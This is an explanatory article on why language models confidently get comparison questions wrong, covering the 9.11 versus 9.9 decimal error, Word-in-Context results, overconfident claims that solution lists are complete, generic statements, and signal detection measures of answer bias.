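# Over-confident failures of language models on comparison questions, and what they show about model reasoning

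## Comparison questions and how a chat model answers them

Language models are programs that continue text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer requests, and they sometimes get simple comparisons wrong while sounding certain. In July 2024, users asked ChatGPT, "9.11 and 9.9, which one is bigger?" It answered 9.11. The larger number is 9.9, which equals 9.90. According to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), the assistant answered correctly once users added the words "in terms of numerical value". Most models now get this question right. In Opper's 2026 poll of AI models, *Which number is larger?*, 41 of the 48 that answered picked 9.9.

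Researchers disagree about whether such an error shows a limit of the model's reasoning or something smaller, such as a misread question or an answer given before any working. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define reasoning as drawing conclusions from available knowledge, and they count as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance or fact. The 9.11 answer qualifies, but this definition is based only on the output and doesn't identify the cause. A more useful term here is "breakdown", meaning a failure on a question that people find easy and that the model seems to have everything it needs to answer. Psychologists and linguists would recognise the problem as one of competence (what a system is able to do) versus performance (what it does in a particular test).

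A comparison question gives two inputs and asks how they are related. It may ask which is larger or older, whether they are the same or different (for instance, whether two sentences use a word with the same meaning), or whether one follows from the other, as "the dog is indoors" follows from "the dog is asleep in the kitchen". It may also ask whether a value is within a limit, such as whether a 23.4 kg suitcase is within a 23 kg allowance. These questions usually have two permitted answers, and sometimes three, which makes them easy to score. On a test with equal numbers of each answer, random guessing scores about 50% with two answers and 33% with three. Answering "yes" every time on a balanced yes/no test also scores 50%, so accuracy alone does not distinguish guessing from over-prediction, which means giving one answer much more often than it is correct.

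### From tokens to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the average at about 0.7 words per token. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

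P(answer | question) = p(a₁ | question) × p(a₂ | question, a₁) × p(a₃ | question, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends only on the text before it, so if the answer word comes first, the model commits to it before writing any explanation.

Testers can let a model write and then search its text for an answer, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to possible answers. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) used the second method. The researchers gave their model, MT-NLG, two sentences, asked whether a certain word was "used in the same way" in both, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The more probable word counted as the model's answer, so a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.31 and "no" a probability of 0.30 would be recorded as answering yes.

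So far this describes a base model, which developers train only to predict text. They show it web pages, books and code, and adjust it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, stress that nothing in this procedure aims at correct answers. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong option and the words "The answer is incorrect because..." is still predicting text as it was trained to.

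Turning a base model into an instruction-tuned model usually takes two stages. In instruction tuning proper, developers train the model on pairs of requests and good responses. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, shows where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins, and only the response tokens count toward the training loss. In preference tuning, each example has a request, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the probable tokens after the marker for the assistant's turn are now, ideally, those of a correct and helpful reply. Chan and colleagues argue that it makes sense to read a wrong answer as a failed attempt at a right one only after this tuning.

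A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its final answer. By the formula above, the answer word then depends on both the question and the working, so a sound intermediate step can make the right answer much more probable, and a bad one much less. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that wrong responses to the 9.11 question always gave the answer in the first sentence and defended it afterwards. Xie then put 30 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo twice, asking for the answer first in one run and the reasoning first in the other, and got contradictory answers on 7 of them. The trial was small, and random sampling may account for some of the 7, but the model had the same knowledge both times, so a knowledge gap does not explain why its answers changed.

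Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, and some of these models let the user set how long, which allows a fairly clean comparison of one model with itself. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 80.2% with reasoning switched off, 89.2% on the low setting (about 130 reasoning tokens per question) and 90.1% on the high setting (522 tokens). The low setting, with roughly a paragraph of working, produced nine of the ten points gained. A model's wrong answer without working is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer with some.

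### Three kinds of confidence, and three sources of error

People describe the 9.11 answer as confident, which can mean three different things. The most visible is an assertive tone, where the response states its answer without a "probably". Training shapes this tone. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, point out that chat models usually open with something like "Certainly" or "Sure", whatever follows. The second is how sure the model says it is when someone asks, as a percentage or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The third is the probability the model gives to the answer, which the user of a chat assistant normally never sees. Researchers with access to the model can read it from the probabilities of the tokens for the options A, B, C and D. They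 can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct and take the probability of the word "true".

A model's token probabilities, the tone of its answer and the confidence it states when asked can easily differ. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, software that picks the more likely token prints "Yes". The sentence after it may well be emphatic, since emphatic sentences often follow a "Yes". If the user then asks for a percentage, the model generates that as text too, and it may be far from 55. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and a model may be calibrated on one of these measures but not another. Whether a model is overconfident, meaning more confident than its accuracy warrants, also depends on the measure. Users who report that ChatGPT was sure about 9.11 are describing its tone.

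Errors also need to be sorted into three kinds. With missing knowledge, the model lacks a fact that the question requires, such as what the places after a decimal point stand for. With faulty inference, it has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps by treating 11 and 9 as whole numbers. With faulty reporting, it reaches the right conclusion but the recorded answer is wrong, because the model names the other option at the end or replies in a form that the scorer cannot read. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test of Irish grammar whose scoring accepted only the letter A or B, provides a clear example of faulty reporting. Given extra context, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote long explanations instead of the letter, and its score fell, which is not evidence that its Irish was weaker.

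*The Illusion of Robustness* sorts errors in a similar way but begins one step earlier. The coder first checks whether the response solved a different problem from the one posed, then whether it rests on a false fact, and then whether it uses a wrong or overgeneralised rule or an invalid inference. Checking for misreading first seems sensible for comparison questions, which are short and often leave the standard of comparison unstated. ChatGPT's recovery after "in terms of numerical value" is consistent with a misreading but does not prove one.

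### GPT-3 and the Word-in-Context test

Doubts about comparison questions in particular go back to the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Brown and colleagues tested it "few-shot", with up to 32 solved examples in the prompt before the new question. One of their tests was Word-in-Context (WiC), which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built to check whether language software tracks the meaning of a word in its sentence.

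Each WiC item has two sentences that share a word, and the respondent says whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bed" has different meanings in "the bed of a river" and "the bed one sleeps in", while "window" has the same meaning in "a window for catching thieves" and "a two-hour window of clear weather". The sentences come from usage examples in dictionaries, chiefly WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, and the correct answer is "same" if the dictionary lists both examples under one sense. Because WordNet draws very fine distinctions (it lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run"), WiC excludes pairs with closely related senses. Four people who each labelled 100 of the remaining items averaged 80% correct. On a sample of the excluded items, people scored 57%.

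GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The test set has 1,400 items, split evenly between the two answers, so guessing would average 50% with a standard error of about 1.3 points, and GPT-3's score is indistinguishable from that. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. BERT-Large, a far smaller model that others had trained on this task, scored 69.6%. GPT-3 scored 92% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. A text predictor can answer COPA questions by judging how likely each option is as a continuation, without considering the two options together.

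Based on this and some related results, Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences or snippets, whether the question was about word use, paraphrase or implication. The evidence for this general claim was uneven. GPT-3 scored 69% on RTE, a two-answer test of implication, which was close to BERT-Large and well above chance. The only other test where it scored near chance was ANLI, a collection of implication questions that its makers selected to be hard for models, and even there it did noticeably better in the third round.

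Brown and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the direction of reading. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, and its internal representation of each token draws only on earlier tokens, so its representation of "bed" in the first sentence cannot use anything from the second. BERT uses context from both sides. Brown and colleagues conjectured that left-to-right processing might hurt performance on tasks that involve looking back and comparing two pieces of text, and they proposed a model of GPT-3's size that reads in both directions.

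Reading in one direction may still be a handicap on WiC, but it does not prevent a model from scoring above chance. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction, stayed at chance with 62 billion parameters and rose clearly above it with 540 billion. MT-NLG, a one-directional model about the same size as the larger PaLM, scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several.

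There is also room to doubt how well the original figure measures ability. Chan and colleagues would object that GPT-3, as a base model, was not trying to answer correctly. The objection has some force, but a prompt full of solved examples makes a correct answer the natural continuation, and GPT-3 scored 92% on COPA with the same method. More strangely, the results that accompany MT-NLG list GPT-3's score on WiC with no examples as 0.00%. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced test. To get every item wrong, a respondent would have to tell the two kinds of item apart perfectly and then swap the answers, so the zero is almost certainly an artefact of how the test was built or scored.

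High scores on WiC should also be interpreted carefully. In *WiC = TSV = WSD*, Hauer and Kondrak (2021) looked up the test sentences among WordNet's examples. This settled about half of them, and they guessed the rest. They scored 76.1%, higher than any system at the time. A model that had memorised WordNet could presumably do something similar.

Partly for this reason, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both makers of WiC, built two new versions of it in *WiC is Not WSD*. The coarse version uses 20 words with plainly different senses, and the fine version keeps the subtle distinctions. They tested six open models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with and without a chain of thought and with and without a list of the word's possible senses. The mean scores were as follows:

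| Prompt | Coarse senses | Fine senses |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 74.9% | 67.7% |
| With chain of thought | 78.5% | 66.8% |
| With list of senses | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| With both | 84.9% | 71.4% |

The best single results were 96.1% on coarse senses and 80.4% on fine ones. These six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are best read as a minimum for what language models can do. The list of senses helps throughout, which supports Zhou and colleagues' view that the plain question is underspecified because it doesn't define how fine a difference in meaning should count. A chain of thought helps only with coarse senses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that with fine senses, writing out the reasoning may lead a model to focus on small differences between the sentences and treat them as differences in meaning.

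These models may not find the comparison itself hard. With the list of senses and a chain of thought, they pick the right sense for a single sentence 92.7% of the time and judge pairs correctly 84.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues think this gap suggests that the paired question adds difficulty, but a pair also gives a model two chances to get a sense wrong. They also ran a version in which the model labels each sentence separately and a mechanical check compares the labels. This raised the smallest Mistral model's accuracy from 61.5% to 82.3%. The other five models averaged about 89.5% when they compared the senses themselves and 90.5% with the mechanical check, so for most of the models the comparing step lowers accuracy very little.

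Zhou and colleagues also had people review a sample of the models' errors, usually with one annotator per item. Of 140 supposed errors on fine senses, the annotators thought the model was right in 76. In 33 it had identified both meanings correctly but given the wrong final answer, and in only 19 had it misunderstood a word. Of 120 supposed errors on coarse senses, misunderstanding was the most common problem, with 54 cases. The annotators agreed with the model in 39, and in 21 only its final answer was wrong. When given the question alone, the models answered "different" on 69.1% of the coarse pairs, although only half the pairs were different. Signal detection theory distinguishes this kind of bias (the criterion) from how well a respondent tells the two kinds of pair apart (sensitivity). A single accuracy figure, such as GPT-3's 49.4%, mixes the two.

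## False claims and false rules stated with confidence

The 9.11 error became public in China and the United States in July 2024. In China it started with a televised singing competition, *Singer 2024*. The South China Morning Post reported that Sun Nan won 13.8% of the online vote and Chanté Moore 13.11%. Some viewers mocked the ranking because they thought 13.11 was larger, and one suggested asking an AI. In the United States, Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute for AI and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, drew attention to the error on X, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9.

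The Chinese news outlet Yicai then asked 12 models the question, and eight chose 9.11. Sixth Tone lists ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi among the eight. The four that correctly chose 9.9 were Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's Ernie, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao. Justifications for 9.11 varied widely, while the models that chose 9.9 tended to reason alike. TechNode adds that Baidu's model compared the parts after the decimal point, and that Tencent's subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative number.

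One answer from a model is weak evidence of how it usually answers. Volkov's *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math* describes another trial with Chinese prompts, in which Doubao answered correctly and Ernie began correctly but ended on the wrong number. Yicai had found that Doubao answered incorrectly and Ernie correctly.

Several rewordings of the question produced the right answer. Adding "in terms of numerical value" worked for both Kimi and ChatGPT. Kimi and Baichuan's Baixiaoying also corrected themselves, and apologised, when a user asked them to reason step by step. Volkov reports that telling a model the numbers were double-precision floating-point (a computer format for decimals) worked too, but that specifying "real numbers" did not, and that role-play prompts helped little. Goodside found that the error appeared only when the two numbers came before the question. But smaller models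 have since failed on "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", where the question comes first, so that condition can't be general.

On OpenAI's user forum, one user in the thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible* found on 20 August that GPT-4o had been fixed, but others still got the old answer. Another thread, *GPt 4o mini is dummber than you can think*, describes GPT-4o mini as "stubborn like a stone" about the error, until a user reported that it had been fixed too. In 2025, users in *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* reported a related error: the chat version of GPT-5 failed on the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, while the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, on its lowest setting, solved it nearly every time.

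By 2026 the original question had become easy for leading models. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered no. In the larger Opper poll, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still chose 9.11. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes 9.11 > 9.9 as a frequent error of state-of-the-art models. The polls don't support that for this pair, but Ni's tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 show that accuracy on decimal comparisons eventually falls as the numbers get longer.

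### How models defend the wrong answer

A wrong answer is more informative when it includes the working. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model correctly writes that both whole-number parts are 9. It then writes, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8," and concludes that 9.11 is larger.

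The only wrong step takes the form of a general rule, that decimals can be compared by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers. The rule comes before the answer, unlike in the answer-first pattern that Xie noticed. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the same model to use tools, and it answered 9.8 after running the comparison as a line of Python. This avoids the false rule but doesn't show whether training removed it.

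Other defences contain no such rule. Volkov describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly expanding 9.11 as 9 + 1/10 + 1/100 and 9.9 as 9 + 9/10, then claiming that 9.11 is larger by 0.01, which doesn't follow from the expansion. In Opper's poll, Llama 3.1 8B restated its answer: "In numerical terms, 9.11 is larger than 9.9." The three responses make much the same error, but only Qwen's includes a reason that would produce it.

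### Proposed causes of the decimal error

A common explanation is token splitting. Ni explains that a tokeniser (the software that cuts text into tokens) often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The two numbers then differ only in their last token, and 11 is more than 9. Volkov points to the identification numbers in OpenAI's tokeniser, where "11" is 994 and "9" is 24, but these are arbitrary labels that a model doesn't compare by size. If the split misleads a model, the more likely reason is that the model has learned from other text that 11 is a larger quantity than 9.

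Token splitting can't be the whole cause. Adding "in terms of numerical value" corrected ChatGPT's answer without changing how the numbers were split. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that with the same style of prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong but 8.7 and 8.12 right. Llama's tokeniser has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it splits both pairs in the same way. The error also doesn't require "11" to be one token, because Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits and Qwen still produced the argument about 11 and 8.

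A second explanation concerns how models represent numbers internally. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They gave each digit t a position on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

They then trained a separate probe for each digit of a number to recover its position. On whole numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit about 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe that treated the whole number as a single position on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

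Levy and Geva altered these digits to test whether Llama uses them. Rotating a digit halfway around the circle should add 5 to it, wrapping round after 9, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, well above the random baseline of 0.1%, and came close in about half. Since most attempts did not produce the exact number, the model may also represent it in other ways.

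Their comparison test is closer to the 9.11 question. They gave Llama pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit and asked which was larger. The model was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. A system that compared numbers by overall size should find 121 and 921 much easier to compare than 121 and 122, but Llama showed no such advantage.

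Still, a digit-by-digit representation doesn't produce the 9.11 error on its own. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 from the left gives the right answer at the first digit after the point, since 9 is greater than 1, and one model in Opper's poll gave this reasoning for 9.9. To get 9.11, the model must also line the digits up wrongly, for instance from the right, as people do with whole numbers. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions to future work, so their results provide no evidence on that step. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also provides evidence that models' internal states encode both the numbers themselves and which of the two is larger.

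The third explanation is that the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, such as which software version is later. Version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, just as section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9 and September 11 comes after September 9. This explanation fits the success of prompts that specified numerical value or a floating-point format, but not the failure of prompts that specified "real numbers", which should have helped just as much. GPT-5's trouble with 5.9 = x + 5.11 is also hard to explain this way, because version numbers aren't normally used in equations.

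Some later models make the reverse mistake, reading version numbers as decimals. 16x Eval, a company that sells model-testing software, asked which *version* was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and explained it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 9.11, but its explanation confused the decimal and version readings. The test was small, but it suggests that newer models may now favour the decimal reading without being much better at telling which reading a question needs.

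In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that silencing neurons tied to Bible verses and dates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved the model's answers to these comparisons. A neuron is one of the small units whose activity the model computes as it processes text, and silencing it means setting that activity to zero. Verses are relevant because verse 11 comes after verse 8 in a chapter of the Bible. Rewording a prompt changes many things at once, whereas this intervention changed only the chosen neurons, so it is better evidence that they contribute to the error.

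What those neurons represent is less certain. Transluce used a specially trained language model to write a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). By automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. But a neuron that responds strongly to Bible verses may also respond to other pairs of numbers with punctuation between them, which would make its label too narrow. Silencing it could then improve the answer even if the model never treated 9.11 as a verse.

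Associations with verses don't fully explain Sandoval's results from the same model. Chapters have a verse 12 as well as a verse 11, so the model should also fail on 8.7 and 8.12, but it doesn't. An association with 11 September can't explain every failure either, because Llama also failed on 10.9 and 10.11, and Volkov reports that Lin got the same error from GPT-4o with other numbers. Sandoval corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11 by replacing part of the computation in one layer of the model, but the same change did nothing for 10.9 and 10.11. It seems most likely that several cues push the model towards the wrong number, and that it fails on a pair when enough of them coincide. Prompt layout is one of those cues, since Llama answered the 9.8 question correctly in a plainer format.

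### False claims that a list is complete

When a model claims to have listed every solution to a problem, it is also making a comparison between its list and the full set. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built a benchmark called MuSoBench to test such claims. Some problems ask for every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, exactly five subsets of 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. Other problems ask for every timetable that fits a set of courses, rooms and teachers without a clash. A search program found all the solutions to each of the 1,700 problems.

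Guan and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions from three families: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Each model answered and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The main measure of success was recall, the share of all correct solutions that the model listed. To measure overconfidence, they sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and recall:

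ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |recall(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, Bₘ is one group of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. If a model reports 90% confidence every time and finds 10% of the solutions, its ECE is 80%.

On the timetables, the ordinary models in all three families had an ECE above 78%. The reasoning versions' ECE was at least 18 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini was in single digits, but the Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models were still above 56%. On harder problems, the ordinary models' recall dropped but their confidence stayed high, while the reasoning models became less confident.

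When asked to recheck their answers, the models found almost no new solutions. New solutions made up at most 0.27% of the total for ordinary models and 3.03% for reasoning models. Rechecking could also make models drop correct solutions. On the timetables, DeepSeek-V3 kept only 6.77% of the correct solutions it had already listed. A more specific hint, "Wait, there may be other solutions", improved the accuracy and completeness of the ordinary models' lists.

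Qwen3-8B could find many of the solutions it missed in a single run. When Guan and colleagues ran it 32 times in thinking mode and pooled its answers, recall rose from 10.0% to 49.6% on the timetables and from 21.2% to 51.4% on the subsets, so a single run evidently stops early. They attribute this to "cognitive rigidity", meaning that the reasoning settles too soon on a narrow set of paths. As support, they show that the model's attention spreads more widely in its middle layers when thinking mode is on. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one small model whose two modes differ in many other ways.

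The word "overconfidence" may overstate what happened here, for two reasons. The prompt's sample answer ended with "Total xxx feasible solutions shown above", so a model that followed the format would state a total even if it would not otherwise have claimed that its list was complete. The confidence question was also ambiguous, because confidence in "the proposed answer" could mean confidence that the list is complete or that the items on it are correct.

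This matters a lot for the results of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. On the subset problems, its recall was 21% and its ECE was 68%, which implies an average confidence of nearly 90% if its confidence was always above recall. Since 86% of the subsets it listed were correct, the model was fairly well calibrated if it was rating the correctness of its items. On the timetables, the implied confidence is about 87%, but only 55% of the listed timetables were correct, so the model was overconfident on either reading.

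### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

"Ducks lay eggs" is a generic sentence, which attributes a property to a kind without a word such as "all", "most" or "some" to specify how many members have it. It is true even though drakes and ducklings don't lay eggs, but a single drake makes "all ducks lay eggs" false. The universal claim therefore doesn't follow from the generic one, and a model that makes this inference answers a comparison question wrongly.

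A generic sentence doesn't simply mean "most" either. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, give the example that people accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They build on a 2022 experiment by Ryu and colleagues, who asked people to rate generic sentences in three ways. Prevalence (P), from 0 to 100, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property. Cue validity (C), from −3 to +3, is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than a similar one. Acceptability (A), also from −3 to +3, is whether people accept the sentence. For sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, the ratings fitted this formula:

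A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

If a property has a prevalence of only 10 but points very strongly to the kind (C = 3), predicted acceptability is about 1.8, and people accept a generic sentence about it. At the same prevalence, a property that points neither way (C = 0) has a predicted acceptability of −1.4, and people reject the sentence. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is acceptable because carrying malaria points strongly to mosquitoes, although few of them carry it. Adding "all" to a generic sentence can therefore turn a claim about a small minority into one about every member.

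Abassy and colleagues cite work by Ralethe and Buys (2022) and Allaway and colleagues (2024), which found that language models overgeneralise from generics to universal claims and have trouble with exceptions. People make this error too, and often accept "All ducks lay eggs". Two other studies that Abassy and colleagues cite suggest that models handle generics inconsistently. Leidinger and colleagues (2024) found that models revise their conclusions when they meet an exception, much as people do, but that their judgements also shift after unrelated or even supporting examples. Peters and colleagues (2026) found that models rate generic claims from science as more generalisable and more credible than people do.

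It is harder to say which quantifier a model should use instead. In 2025 Cilleruelo and colleagues used models' word probabilities to estimate the hidden quantifier in natural generic sentences. In 2026 Calderón and colleagues argued that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. If they are right, a test that offers only "all", "most" and "some" has no fully correct option for many sentences, although "all" is clearly wrong for ducks.

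Abassy and colleagues tested twelve models, including two recent reasoning models, on 84 sentences from the human experiment and 732 from Cilleruelo and colleagues' collection. The models' ratings depended on prevalence and cue validity in roughly the way people's do, though less clearly, and depended most on whether a sentence was factually true. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are. When six small models explained their ratings, the explanations that ended in rejection often included the objection that the sentence was inaccurate or overgeneralised.

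These models evidently can, to some extent, distinguish what is common in a kind from what is characteristic of it. But a model that judges well whether to accept a generic sentence could still judge badly what follows from it. Abassy and colleagues measured only acceptance, so their results don't show how often current models treat a claim about "ducks" as a claim about "all ducks".

### A slip or a rule

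A model that gets 9.8 and 9.11 wrong may have slipped on one pair, or it may be following a false rule that covers every pair of decimals. The two can be hard to tell apart from a single response, even one that states a rule. But Qwen's rule predicts a particular pattern of errors, and Sandoval's five pairs allow a rough check, though on Llama rather than Qwen:

| Pair | Answer by the false rule | Llama, simple prompt | Llama, question-and-answer prompt |
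|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 | correct | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 | correct | correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 | correct | correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 | correct | correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 | unclear | wrong |

The false rule gives the wrong answer for all five pairs. Llama was wrong on two of them with one prompt and clearly wrong on none with the other, so it doesn't follow the rule in general. Five pairs is a very small sample, though, and Qwen might behave differently. The errors reported in July 2024 also look more like slips than like use of a false rule, because the models that were wrong gave many different justifications and small changes in wording corrected their answers.

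To show that Qwen follows the rule it stated, researchers would need its answers to a few hundred pairs for which the rule and the correct method disagree. They would also have to rule out other false rules. For example, "the longer decimal is larger" also gives 9.11 over 9.8. For 3.04 and 3.7, however, that rule gives 3.04, while Qwen's rule compares 4 with 7 and happens to give the right answer. Researchers could also test the effect of adding a zero to 9.8. A model that follows Qwen's rule should correctly choose 9.80 over 9.11, since 80 is more than 11, but should also say that 9.80 is larger than 9.8.

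Even a perfect match would not show that the rule written in the working influenced the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the false rule with the correct one, or with a different false one, and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes to fit each new rule, the written rule has some influence. If the model chooses 9.11 whatever the rule, the sentence was probably just a plausible thing to write before that answer.

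The same approach works for generics. "All ducks lay eggs" implies that any particular drake lays eggs. If a model accepts the first claim but rejects the second when asked, it isn't applying the universal claim as a rule, and its "all ducks" may just mean "ducks in general".

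## One answer given too often

Over-prediction, unlike a false rule about decimals, can't be seen in a single response. "Equivalent" is a reasonable answer to any one pair of programs, so the problem appears only when a model gives that answer to nearly every pair. Even then, accuracy may not reveal it, because models that differ in both ability and bias toward one answer can get the same score.

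### Separating ability from leaning

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory as applicable wherever people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. It starts from two rates. For example, a model might be asked whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every valid input. The hit rate, H, is the share of equivalent pairs that the model calls equivalent. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-equivalent pairs that it calls equivalent. Accuracy on a balanced test is ½[H + (1 − F)], so raising both rates by the same amount leaves accuracy unchanged.

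The theory also includes a simple account of how answers arise. Each pair gives the respondent some amount of evidence for equivalence, and equivalent pairs tend to give more of it. The respondent answers "equivalent" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind of pair, and the two distributions have the same spread. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between their means in standard deviations, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. It follows that

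H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With z as the inverse of Φ, solving for the two unknowns gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A respondent who can't tell the two kinds of pair apart has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the respondent leans towards answering "equivalent", and a positive c means they lean towards "not equivalent".

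Suppose two models take a balanced test. Model 1 answers "equivalent" for 95% of the equivalent pairs and 70% of the non-equivalent pairs. Model 2 answers "equivalent" for 62.5% of the equivalent pairs and 37.5% of the non-equivalent pairs.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 95% | 62.5% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 70% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 0.64 |
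| Criterion (c) | −1.08 | 0 |
| Accuracy if c were 0 | 71% | 62.5% |

For Model 1, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.70) is 0.524, so d′ (their difference) is 1.12 and c (minus half their sum) is −1.08. For any given d′, accuracy on a balanced test is highest when c is 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2). With c at 0, Model 1 would therefore score Φ(0.56), or about 71%. It would miss more of the equivalent pairs but give far fewer false alarms.

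Model 1's results suggest that it has a fair amount of information about the pairs but gets some wrong because its threshold is badly placed. Moving the threshold would help, and testers can sometimes do this by correcting for label bias. Model 2 doesn't favor either answer, so it would need better evidence to improve, from more knowledge or more reasoning.

The Word-in-Context results on coarse senses resemble Model 1's, except that the lean is towards "different". The six models were 74.9% accurate and answered "different" 69.1% of the time, which implies that they answered "same" to about 56% of the same-sense pairs and 6% of the others, giving a d′ of about 1.7. With a neutral criterion they would have scored about 80%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the original test, so its H and F were almost equal and its d′ was about 0, whatever its lean.

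These calculations assume equal spreads, which may be wrong for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well models told their own correct answers from incorrect ones. For instruction-tuned models, the spread of the evidence in the noise cases was 0.52 to 0.63 times the spread in the signal cases. If Model 1's spread for non-equivalent pairs were 0.6 times its spread for equivalent pairs, its best threshold would give about 81% accuracy. If the non-equivalent pairs had the wider spread instead, the best threshold would give about 64%. One pair of rates can therefore show that a model leans toward one answer, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much accuracy the lean loses.

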